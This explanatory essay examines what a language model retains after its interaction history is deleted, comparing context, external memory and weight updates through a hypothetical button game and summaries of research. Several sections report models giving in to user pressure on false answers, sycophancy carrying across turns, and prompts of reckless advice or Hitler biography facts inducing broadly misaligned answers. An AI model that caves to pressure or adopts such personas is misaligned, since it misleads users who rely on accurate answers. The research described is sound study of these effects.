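# What a language model keeps when its interaction history is removed: context, external memory and weight updates compared

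## Where a language model's past can be kept

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Software draws one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the context, which is the text the model reads when it produces an answer, including any earlier turns still in the prompt.

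In ordinary use, a language model's weights stay the same from one message to the next. Its behaviour can still shift a good deal within a long conversation or over a series of rewarded choices, and observers often describe the shift as they would a change in a person, saying that the model has grown cautious or has come to prefer one option. Whether such a description is right depends on where the earlier experience is kept. Experience can affect later behaviour through three retention channels. It can remain in the context, or it can be stored in an external memory, a set of records outside the model that software retrieves and inserts into the context. Somebody can also train the model further on the experience, which changes the weights.

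A hypothetical game shows the difference. In each round, a model chooses button A or B, and a program awards one point for B and none for A. The program records each round in a log that stays in the prompt. Suppose the model chooses B about half the time in the first round and nine times in ten by the twentieth, and someone then deletes the log.

### Behaviour as a function of weights and context

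In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model's policy is π_θ(a | c), the probability of action a given context c, where θ stands for all the model's weights. In the button game, a is the text "A" or "B", and c is the task description, q, followed by whatever part of the log the model can read. A model is frozen if θ doesn't change during the period of interest.

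Work on in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves at a task with its weights fixed, uses the same notation. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the recorded history starts empty, and each step appends the latest state, action and reward. The agent adapts only because this record grows. With a language model, someone must also decide how to turn the record into text. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) uses a rendering function, which determines what the prompt keeps from each past attempt and in what form. The simplest version puts every action and its reward into a fixed template, much like the button log. Another version might keep only a line of advice, such as "B pays". In both cases, the history affects the next choice only through the text in c.

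The same is true of an external memory. Call the stored records M, and let R(q, M) be the text that the software assembles from the task q and whatever it retrieves from M. The model's behaviour is then π_θ(a | R(q, M)). If the software retrieves nothing, even a thousand rounds of the button game stored in M will not change the probability of B.

A system built around a frozen model can still improve in a lasting way. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) describes a frozen inner model and an outer policy that picks one of 729 context configurations for each task. The configurations combine choices about prompt style, tools and retrieval, memory, planning, verification and the number of steps allowed. Rewards train the outer policy, and the inner model's weights never change. Wiping such a system's stored interaction history but leaving the trained outer policy in place would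 remove only part of its past. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems go on learning after their first training, groups memories, skill libraries and interaction protocols together as the "harness" around a model. It treats the harness, like the weights, as a place where capability accumulates. What "the AI" has kept therefore depends on whether the term refers to the network or to the whole product.

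### Why a frozen model must return to its earlier behaviour

Delete the log, leave θ alone, and make sure that no memory puts anything back into the prompt. The probability that the model names B is then:

Before the game: π_θ(B | q)

After the game, with the log gone: π_θ(B | q)

The task text q and θ have not changed, so the output distribution has not changed either. If the model began at one half, it is back at one half, however many rounds the game lasted. "Empty context" here means a context that keeps the task description but contains neither the history nor anything derived from it. Context-free behaviour is what the model does with an empty context, and history-conditioned behaviour is what it does with the log in view.

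This result needs no experiment, and a paper that reported it as a finding about forgetting would be describing its own set-up. The argument applies to the model's answer probabilities, so individual answers can still differ. A model that names B half the time might by chance name it seven times in ten before the game and four times in ten afterwards. Sampling must also work the same way both times, since changing its settings can itself shift the answers.

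The argument assumes a complete reset, which may be hard to check in a commercial product. A memory feature may have saved a one-line summary of the game, or the provider may have switched to a newer model. If a preference for B survives after the log is apparently gone, and chance is not the explanation, it is reasonable to infer that the reset left some channel open. Experiments are still needed to find out how much of the preference a weight update on the game would retain, and whether a preference acquired through any of the channels would carry over to a game with levers instead of buttons.

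### Responding to a history and learning from it

The model is frozen, so it computes the same function from logs to button probabilities as the log grows. A log full of rewarded Bs produces a high probability of B, and the same function would have produced a high probability of A if the program had rewarded A instead. The model was capable of both responses before the first round, and the log determined which one appeared.

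Earlier training built that function by adjusting the weights until the network made use of records of actions and outcomes in its prompt, whether or not developers intended this. New learning, in the sense of a change to the function itself, would require training the model on the log, which turns θ into θ′. After that, π_θ′(B | q) can differ from π_θ(B | q) with no log in the prompt. Developers can use context distillation to produce this kind of change, training a model to answer without a given context as it would with it. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) makes the same distinction. It defines in-context reinforcement learning by the agent's adaptation through the context, whereas ordinary online reinforcement learning allows the weights to change after each new experience.

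A model can respond sensibly to a log it has never processed before without any new durable learning, because a fixed function can handle new inputs. A pocket calculator adds pairs of numbers that nobody has ever typed into it, and its circuits are the same afterwards. Similarly, a model that copes with an unfamiliar log is generalising with a history-conditioned policy it already has, which may be all that a user needs.

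The idea of using one learning process to build another is older than today's language models. In 2016 two groups trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a changing internal state from one step to the next, on families of reward problems. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) described this as "slow" and "fast" reinforcement learning. The slow algorithm adjusts the weights over many training problems. The trained network then carries out the fast algorithm on a new problem, keeping the algorithm's state in its activations, the temporary values that change with every input. The network received its past actions and rewards as input and kept its internal state between episodes of the same problem. The researchers cleared that state before the next problem.

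They tested the result on bandit problems, which resemble the button game in that each of several options gives a reward with its own unknown probability. With ten options and 100 pulls, the trained network averaged 83.5 points over 1,000 problems, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a strong classical method. In the hardest setting, with 50 options and 500 pulls, the network scored 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When the researchers trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins method, it performed about as well as the Gittins index. The network could therefore represent a better fast algorithm than the one slow training had found, which illustrates that the quality of in-context adaptation depends on the earlier training.

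Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, ran a version even closer to the button game. Their network played two-armed bandits for 20,000 training episodes of 100 trials each. They then set the learning rate to zero, so that the weights could no longer change, and ran 300 new episodes, resetting the internal state at the start of each. The network still learned to favor the better arm within an episode, more efficiently than two standard algorithms but less efficiently than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance. Improvement within an episode thus required the reward as an input but no change to the weights.

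### In-context and in-weights learning

Both of those groups designed the training so that adaptation would appear. Large language models also developed this ability, although their developers mostly did not design the training to produce it. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model generalises from examples in its prompt with no update to its weights. In-weights learning is the slower, conventional kind, in which training stores information in the parameters.

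In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested in-context learning and in-weights learning separately. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters followed by a ninth image to label. To test in-context learning, they used characters the model had never seen and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, so the model could get the answer only from the context. To test in-weights learning, they kept the labels from training but left the queried character out of the context, so the model had to rely on its weights.

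The training data determined which ability emerged. In-context learning grew stronger when the same characters appeared in clusters within a sequence and when there were many rare characters, but these changes weakened in-weights learning. The two coexisted when character frequencies were skewed in a similar way to word frequencies in natural language. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not acquire in-context learning. This should be read as a finding about ordinary training data, because the 2016 results show that recurrent networks can learn to adapt in context when the training is designed for that purpose.

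The division is useful but imperfect because in-context learning can itself rely partly on information in the weights, as Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In the button game, the model gets the fact that B paid from the log, but its tendency to repeat what paid comes from the weights. Singh and colleagues trained similar small transformers for far longer than Chan and colleagues had, and in-context learning emerged and then gave way to in-weights learning as training went on. "Transient" in their title refers to this change during training, not to behaviour that fades once the examples leave the prompt. A weight update can therefore change how strongly a model responds to a log in the button game, as well as which button it favours without one.

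The two sources of information can also conflict. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, used sentences such as "The happy is dog", where word order marks "happy" as a noun but the stored information about the word marks it as an adjective. As training went on, the language models they examined relied more on the stored information and less on position. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) includes a test in which the prompt stated that an invented person lived in an invented city and then asked where that person lived. The base model repeated the city from the prompt, but a fine-tuned copy (one given further training) named a different city, although it still followed the prompt for some other names. A log full of rewarded Bs may likewise have little effect on a model whose weights favour A strongly enough.

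### Does in-context learning count as learning?

In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed that the original training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks and that the trained model stays fixed as examples are added to the prompt. Under those assumptions, they proved that a model can pick up such a task from a limited number of examples. They concluded that this process is more about identifying a task than learning it. On this reading, the model would use the button log to identify "the game where B pays" among the games it can already play.

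*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) gives reasons for answering both yes and no. The case for yes starts from a standard definition in learning theory, "probably approximately correct" learning. Under this definition, a learner has learned a task if, with high probability, its error on new examples stays below a chosen bound, even when those examples come from a different distribution than the ones it saw. The definition doesn't limit how the learner does this, so a frozen model together with the examples in its prompt can qualify.

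One reason to doubt that in-context learning is learning is that the model observes the examples without encoding them, whereas a conventional learner would store what it had seen, for instance by updating its weights. The other reason comes from experiments in which De Wynter tested four models on nine tasks, such as checking whether a path through a maze is valid, with about 1.89 million predictions per model. Accuracy generally rose with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100. It fell as the test cases moved away from the distribution of the examples, most steeply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy also differed widely between closely related tasks. The best average was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string and 63% for the maze. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

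The brittleness objection applies to the particular models tested, which were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two smaller ones. Reasoning models were out of scope, and newer systems may well do better. The lack of encoding is a different kind of objection, because it follows from the frozen weights and would remain however accurate the models became.

How much the lack of encoding matters depends on whether learning has to outlast its input. In de Wynter's formal version, the learner is the model with its examples, so deleting the examples removes part of the learner, and the definition doesn't specify what the remainder should be able to do. De Wynter also sets aside theories of learning that require a learner to store knowledge and retrieve it after arbitrary periods. Hou and colleagues make persistence the key distinction for learning after deployment, and note that extra computation on a single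 query usually leaves the system unchanged once the query is complete. The model in the button game may have learned to choose B by round twenty under de Wynter's definition, but under Hou and colleagues' stricter standard the frozen model has learned nothing, though a product that saved the log to an external memory might have. A persistent disposition is a changed tendency that remains after a complete reset and appears in situations unlike the training ones. A claim that the model itself has acquired one must meet the stricter standard.

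## How a history in the context changes behaviour

A frozen model cannot meet that stricter standard, but a history can still change its behaviour a great deal while the history remains in the context. The change comes from the same computation that the model performs on any prompt.

A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's activation, and a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the result. The weights in both parts are the same for every prompt. When a model in the button game is about to name a button, attention brings in information from log entries such as "B, one point", so the MLP works on different numbers than it would without the log.

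### An equivalent change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a small change to the MLP's weights would have exactly the same effect on a block's output as the context does. Let a be the activation that attention produces for the current token, or query, when the context is absent, and let δ be the amount by which the context shifts it. The first layer of the MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. With the context present, it therefore computes W(a + δ). The same result comes from removing the context and adding this matrix to W:

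ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and the two cancel. So (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ), and the rest of the block receives the same input as before. The matrix ΔW has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. Other changes to W would also work, but ΔW is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

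The proof requires that a is non-zero and that the network after the attention layer begins with an ordinary weight matrix. The formula above covers a single block without skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. A more general version covers stacks of blocks with skip connections, and changes a vector as well as a matrix in each block. When Dherin and colleagues checked that version on a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to a block modelled on Google's Gemma models, provided no component of an intermediate result inside the MLP is zero.

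The update is called "implicit" because the computer never calculates ΔW or adds it to the weights, so the model does not retrain itself as it reads. The equivalence also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it cannot by itself show that a model has learned something useful. A separate comparison in the same paper gives better evidence of learning. On regression problems, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from training the MLP on the same examples, and they reduced the error in a similar way.

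### A worked example

The equivalent update also depends on the query. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs whose weight matrix W is the identity, so it leaves its input unchanged. The query's activation is a = (1, 0), and the context shifts it by δ = (0, 1). With the context, the layer outputs (1, 1).

Since W is the identity, Wδ is (0, 1), and ‖a‖² is 1. The formula gives a matrix ΔW whose rows are (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the sum by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), so the patched layer reproduces the effect of the context exactly.

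Given a second query with the activation (0, 1), the same patched layer outputs (0, 1), just as it did before the patch. If the real context were in the prompt and shifted this query by (0, 1) too, the output would be (0, 2). Reproducing that result takes a different update, with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). In the button game, an update that replaced the log for the question "Which button?" might have no effect on the answer to "Which lever?", although the log itself could have influenced both answers.

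A single matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) would work for both of these queries, but it would fail on a third, (1, 1), where it gives (1, 3) and the context gives (1, 2). Adding a constant to the layer's output would fix this toy case, but attention generally produces a different shift for each query. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed update can represent a context exactly, though they found that one could approximate it. They fitted a fixed "thought patch" to up to 100 queries in a one-layer transformer, and its error on new queries fell as they fitted it to more queries. But someone would have to compute such a patch and write it into the weights, which would be a real weight update. In ordinary use, no patch is written to the weights, and the model recomputes the context's effect for each token.

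### How strongly a history acts

One way to measure a history's influence is to test whether a behaviour in one answer makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) does this for refusals, factual errors and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says. It estimates the probability that an answer shows the behaviour if the previous answer did, and the probability that an answer lacks it if the previous one lacked it. These two probabilities add up to 1 if the previous answer makes no difference, and to 2 if the model never switches.

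The effect of the previous answer can be measured by adding the probability that a behaviour recurs after an answer that showed it to the probability that it stays absent after an answer that didn't. A sum of 1 means the previous answer had no effect. Across three open models and six datasets, the sum averaged 1.31. It was highest for refusals, at 1.57 and 1.59 on two datasets, compared with 1.12 and 1.13 for factual errors. On one of the refusal datasets, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other answer. The most recent answer had the most influence, but answers two and three turns back still had some. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had sums between 0.99 and 1.40 on the four datasets used to test them, which did not include refusals.

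These figures probably overstate the effect of the history. The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model may refuse two dangerous requests in a row without the first refusal influencing the second. They therefore ran a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the question fixed and varying whether the previous answer had shown the behaviour. All six sums were still above 1, which supports a real effect of the history, but those for the refusal datasets were only 1.17 and 1.05.

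Carryover mostly disappeared when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the conversation jumped between unrelated topics, even though the model's internal activations still separated answers with the behaviour from answers without it about as clearly as before. They infer that a history needs to be coherent to have its usual influence. Shuffling also makes neighbouring questions less similar, so some of the drop may have come from the questions themselves. Either way, a run of refusals is weak evidence of what the model will do once the subject changes, even if every refusal is still in the prompt.

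A history can also change the opinions in a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context, and then asked the same question again. They define a belief shift as the change from p(y | x, ∅), the distribution of answers y to question x with an empty context, to p(y | x, c), the distribution after text c has accumulated.

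After debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. Reading had smaller effects. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Because a model's answers are partly random, some answers might have changed without any text in between, so the differences between conditions are more informative than any single percentage.

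The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a particular tool implied a position. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choice of action in 40.0% of cases and GPT-5 in 40.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated view, while GPT-5 changed them less often. In longer persuasion conversations, stated views moved mostly in the early rounds, but actions continued to change. Someone who only asked a model for its opinion could therefore misjudge how much the history had changed how it would act.

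### How much history the model can see

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of history directly. Two or three copies of the same model played one of four games in which a player can gain in the short term by acting against the group's interests. Each game had up to 500 rounds, and the researchers told the players in the prompt that another round was very likely. Players could see the decisions from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Seven models were tested in all four games, giving 28 model-game combinations.

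In 18 of the 28 combinations, cooperation declined as the visible record grew. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in five combinations.

| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods Game | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 50.4 | 13.1 | 4.0 |
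| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Traveler's Dilemma | 35.2 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Showing a model just one or two past rounds could raise its cooperation from almost none to a high level. The effect of showing more rounds depended on the model and the game. Llama-3.3-70B kept cooperating in the Public Goods Game however many rounds it was shown, but its cooperation in the Trust Game fell from 100% with one round to about 33% with ten. It would be misleading to call any of these models cooperative or uncooperative without saying how many past rounds were in the prompt.

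In a further test, two copies of the same model played each other, one able to see two rounds of the record and the other 80. In the Trust Game, the copy of Llama-4-Scout-17B that could see 80 rounds cooperated less often than its partner, by 28 percentage points. Both copies had the same weights and had played the same rounds, so they differed only in how much of the record they could read.

### What in the history does the work

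A longer record both lengthens the prompt and shows the model more past defections. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation in the Trust Game recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and fell again as they put more of the real rounds back. Since the prompt length stayed the same, the content of the record must account for much of the decline. The test also shows that a history need not be true to affect a model's behaviour.

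The text that a model writes before its decision also affects that decision, because it becomes part of the context. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of one game when it gave only its choice, but in 6.9% of rounds when it had to write its reasoning first. This was the most extreme case, but asking for reasoning generally made the decline in cooperation worse. The researchers suggest that the written reasoning often listed past defections, which made retaliation easier to justify.

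In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the rewards in its history, as the button game might suggest. They used two sets of programming problems and a text-based science game. The model attempted the same problem repeatedly, and its prompt showed earlier attempts with their rewards. In the programming tasks, the reward was the share of tests the program passed. The researchers compared true rewards with flipped rewards, which gave the best attempts the lowest scores, with random rewards, and with no rewards.

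The model did clearly better with earlier attempts and their true rewards in the prompt than with no earlier attempts. It did about as well when the rewards were random or left out. Even with flipped rewards, it performed well above the baseline, though slightly worse than with true rewards on the programming problems. Six models then received fixed sets of earlier attempts, so that only the rewards differed between conditions. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 133 improved in a way that did not depend on correct rewards, 14 improved in a way that did, and 213 did not improve.

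The rewards in the prompt affected the models' output, but much less than the attempts did. With no earlier attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of one model's programs happened to match an attempt in the stored set. Showing it those attempts without rewards raised the figure to 34.3%. The model also copied bad attempts. It reproduced the worst attempt 0.7% of the time without seeing it, 3.1% after seeing it, and 2.5% when the prompt also gave the attempt's true low score. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the model's rate of repeating it from 3.0% to 13.2%, a far larger change than any the rewards produced.

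The attempts did not have to be correct, or even to run. Performance stayed about the same when the researchers shuffled the lines of earlier programs or inserted errors that stopped them from running. Performance on the programming problems fell by about half when the attempts came from a different problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating relevant examples, and that the process resembles ordinary in-context learning more than reinforcement learning.

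That conclusion should not extend to every task with rewards. A model can often judge an earlier program by reading it, so a score may add little. In the button game, the labels "A" and "B" don't indicate which button is better, so the model can learn this only from the rewards. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained in 2016 also had to rely on rewards, and their performance fell to chance without the reward input. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, report that language models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters learned difficult classification tasks in context from rewards alone. The tests included abstract labels, whose wording gives no clue to the right answer. They too found limits in how well the models reasoned about errors.

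The two sets of results are compatible if models use rewards when the task gives them little other information. Kwon and colleagues also left out models with more than 100 billion parameters, models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context, and systems that summarise past attempts instead of showing them in full. Their experiments are still a good reason for caution, because a model that improves over a series of rewarded attempts may be benefiting only from having the attempts in view. Researchers should check that changing only the rewards changes the model's behaviour accordingly before they call the improvement reward learning.

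### Narrow examples and broad effects

A history can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with it. In emergent misalignment, a model that has adapted to a narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first found this after fine-tuning, and Afonin and colleagues later reported that examples in a prompt could produce it without any weight update.

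*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether reading harmful text is enough to cause the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview received sets of eight answers that gave reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. In one condition, the prompt presented the answers as examples of how the assistant responds, and ended where the next response would begin. In the other, it presented the same answers as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions on a broad range of subjects, and a second model scored its answers.

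Presenting the advice as examples rather than documents raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. The rate with documents stayed below 1%. The gap remained when the researchers dropped every question that touched on money, physical risk, medicine, illegality or vulnerable people. On the 35 questions left, the financial examples produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time and the financial documents 1.1%. People who rated a sample of the answers without knowing which condition each came from also found a large gap.

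The effect depended on whether the prompt invited the model to carry on in the same way, not on the question-and-answer format, which had no effect when a label described the answers as bad examples or as someone else's case. An explicit instruction to continue the style of the harmful documents raised the rate from 0% to 68.0%. The same kind of instruction had no effect when the documents contained safe advice, so both the harmful content and the invitation to continue were necessary.

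The effect also varied between models. Grok 4.1 often followed harmful answers presented as its own earlier turns, but rarely followed those presented as tool output. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents. In Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them, and the effect weakened in longer contexts as the model refused more often. The results therefore show in-context emergent misalignment only in certain models with certain kinds of prompt.

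Harmless text can have a broad effect too. In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled the prompt with first-person answers that gave innocuous facts about Adolf Hitler's life without naming him. With about six such facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered biographical questions as Hitler half the time, and with more it almost always did. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. The drop was smaller on a wider set of 38 questions, from about 91 to about 74.

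Other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, barely changed the model's persona, even with 90 facts in the prompt. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on a coherent character that the model learned well in training. If so, the facts in the prompt determine which character the model continues, and most of its output in that character comes from the weights.

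### Why a broad effect need not be a lasting one

These broad effects are not enough to show that the model has a new disposition. We may reasonably suspect a change of outlook in a person who reads reckless financial advice and then gives reckless answers about friendship, but to infer a persistent disposition in a language model, we would need to test it after the examples are removed. The experiments on emergent misalignment in context test only whether the behaviour spreads, because the examples are still in the prompt when the model answers the unrelated questions.

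A history can still affect behaviour in a new conversation if it is put back into the context. Berczi and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, but they placed the same biographical facts at the start of every one. Those facts produced the persona anew each time, though a reader who saw only the answers might think it had carried over from one conversation to the next. Without the facts, the model's original answer probabilities would have returned, as they do in the button game without the log.

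Even when the weights and the examples in the context stay the same, a small change elsewhere in the prompt can determine which behaviour appears. In another test, the same researchers mixed the facts about Hitler with ordinary statements by an AI assistant, and put marker tags around only the facts about Hitler. The model then answered as Hitler when a question carried the tags, and mostly as an assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the assistant's statements reversed the pattern. Liu and colleagues found that a system message telling Gemini to treat the harmful block as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from between 40% and 56% to none.

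## What happens when the history is taken away

To find out how much a behaviour depends on a history, researchers can remove the history and measure the behaviour again. This takes three measurements: one before the model has any history (the baseline), one with the history in the context, and one after the reset. The retention fraction combines them:

retention fraction = (behaviour after reset − baseline) / (behaviour with history − baseline)

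In the button game, the model chose B 50% of the time at first and 90% of the time with the log in its context. If it still chose B 70% of the time after the reset, the fraction would be (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5, meaning that half of the change survived. The fraction is 1 if the whole change survived and 0 if none of it did.

### What a non-zero fraction means for a frozen model

Since a frozen model returns to its original answer probabilities after a complete reset, its true retention fraction is zero.

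An experimenter who estimates the baseline and the behaviour after the reset from sampled answers will usually see some difference by chance, even if the reset removes the whole effect of the history. With 100 answers before the game and 100 after the reset, and a true rate of one half, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Since the log's effect is 40 points, the estimated fraction that remains has a standard error of about 0.18, and an estimate of 0.3 would be unremarkable. With 10,000 answers each time, the standard error of the fraction falls to about 0.02. The estimate is also useless when the history had little effect, because the denominator is close to zero.

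If the fraction is clearly above zero after enough sampling, the experimenter should first suspect a leak, meaning some record of the history that the reset missed. They should also check that the final question was the same in all three measurements.

### Four operations that people call a reset

Experiments differ in what they actually take out of the prompt:

- Deletion removes the whole history and everything derived from it. With a frozen model, it tests whether the reset was complete.
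- Truncation removes part of the history, such as the most recent turns, and tests which part the behaviour depends on.
- Replacement puts neutral text where the history, or one piece of it, used to be. Because the prompt keeps roughly the same length and format, this tests whether the content mattered.
- An instruction to ignore the history removes nothing. It tests whether the model can disregard text that is still in its context.

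In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested all four kinds of operation on the same multiple-choice questions. In each conversation, a user argued for one wrong answer, starting with a mild suggestion and ending with strong insistence. Shnaidman measured the probability that the model gave to that answer, reading it directly from the model's output instead of sampling answers, which removes the sampling noise described above. The experiment covered seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters and two benchmarks of 500 questions each: TruthfulQA-MC, which tests common misconceptions, and the harder MMLU-Pro.

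The simplest operation was a message asking the model to ignore the earlier pressure and answer factually. The table gives the average probability of the wrong answer for four of the models. The last column shows the retention fraction calculated from those averages.

| Model and benchmark | Baseline | After pressure | After the instruction | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA-MC | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 | 0.68 |
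| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA-MC | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA-MC | 0.076 | 0.933 | 0.113 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA-MC | 0.105 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 0.80 |

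Mistral-7B kept four fifths of the change on MMLU-Pro after the user asked it to start afresh. The whole argument was still in the prompt, so this result is not evidence of a lasting disposition. The last column measures how badly the models followed an instruction to disregard text, and larger or newer models may follow such an instruction better.

Stronger wording helped very little. Shnaidman counted a combination of model and benchmark as recovered if five measures, including accuracy and the probability of the wrong answer, returned to within narrow limits of the baseline. The plain instruction led to recovery in 2 of 14 combinations, as did a retraction by the user and a reset message with the authority of a system instruction. Asking the model to verify its answer led to recovery in 3. Deleting the conversation, or just every turn that contained pressure, led to recovery in all 14.

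Deletion scored perfectly, as expected from the argument about frozen models. This confirms that the experiment had no leak and shows that a leftover request to answer factually did not affect the result.

Removing only part of the history is more informative because the result doesn't follow from the frozen weights. In five combinations where the pressure had left a large effect, the probability of the wrong answer averaged 0.462 above baseline when the model had the full history and an instruction to ignore it. Removing the strongest turn of pressure reduced this excess to 0.408. Removing the medium turn as well reduced it to 0.278, so the mildest part of the history was enough to sustain about 60% of the excess. The excess fell to 0.001 only when every turn with pressure was removed.

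When neutral dialogue replaced the pressure, the probability of the wrong answer stayed within 0.007 of the baseline on average, so conversation length does not explain the effect.

Behaviour can also return to normal while the history is still present. In one condition, Shnaidman left all the pressure in the prompt and added trusted evidence built from the benchmark's own answers. Average accuracy rose from 36.8% with the plain instruction to 92.9%, and the probability of the wrong answer fell below the baseline. A fraction of zero is weak evidence that a reset removed the history, since something else in the prompt may be counteracting it.

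### Comparing a full history with a fresh start

Comparing a full history with an empty one can be misleading if the prompts also differ in other ways. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with factual questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the model in up to four increasingly insistent turns. As soon as the model adopted the user's false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and ran several separate tests from that point.

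Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, adopted the false answer on 300 of 313 questions. When asked those 300 again, it answered 24 (8%) correctly with the conversation retained and 267 (89%) correctly in a fresh context. The gap may not be due entirely to removing the history, because the fresh prompt also told the model to answer independently from its own knowledge, the retained prompt was worded differently, and the random seeds differed. The model also gave 118 correct answers to a new paraphrase after five neutral exchanges, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the delay.

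The researchers therefore ran a stricter comparison on 46 saved cases from a separate set of questions, keeping the final question and the seed the same. Only the preceding history varied:

| What came before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, with the pressure and the false answer | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
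| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The difference between the full conversation and the neutral acknowledgement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other differences did not, and neither did the corresponding results for a Qwen and a DeepSeek model. The experiment is evidence that the history had a large effect on one small model, in cases selected because that model had already given in.

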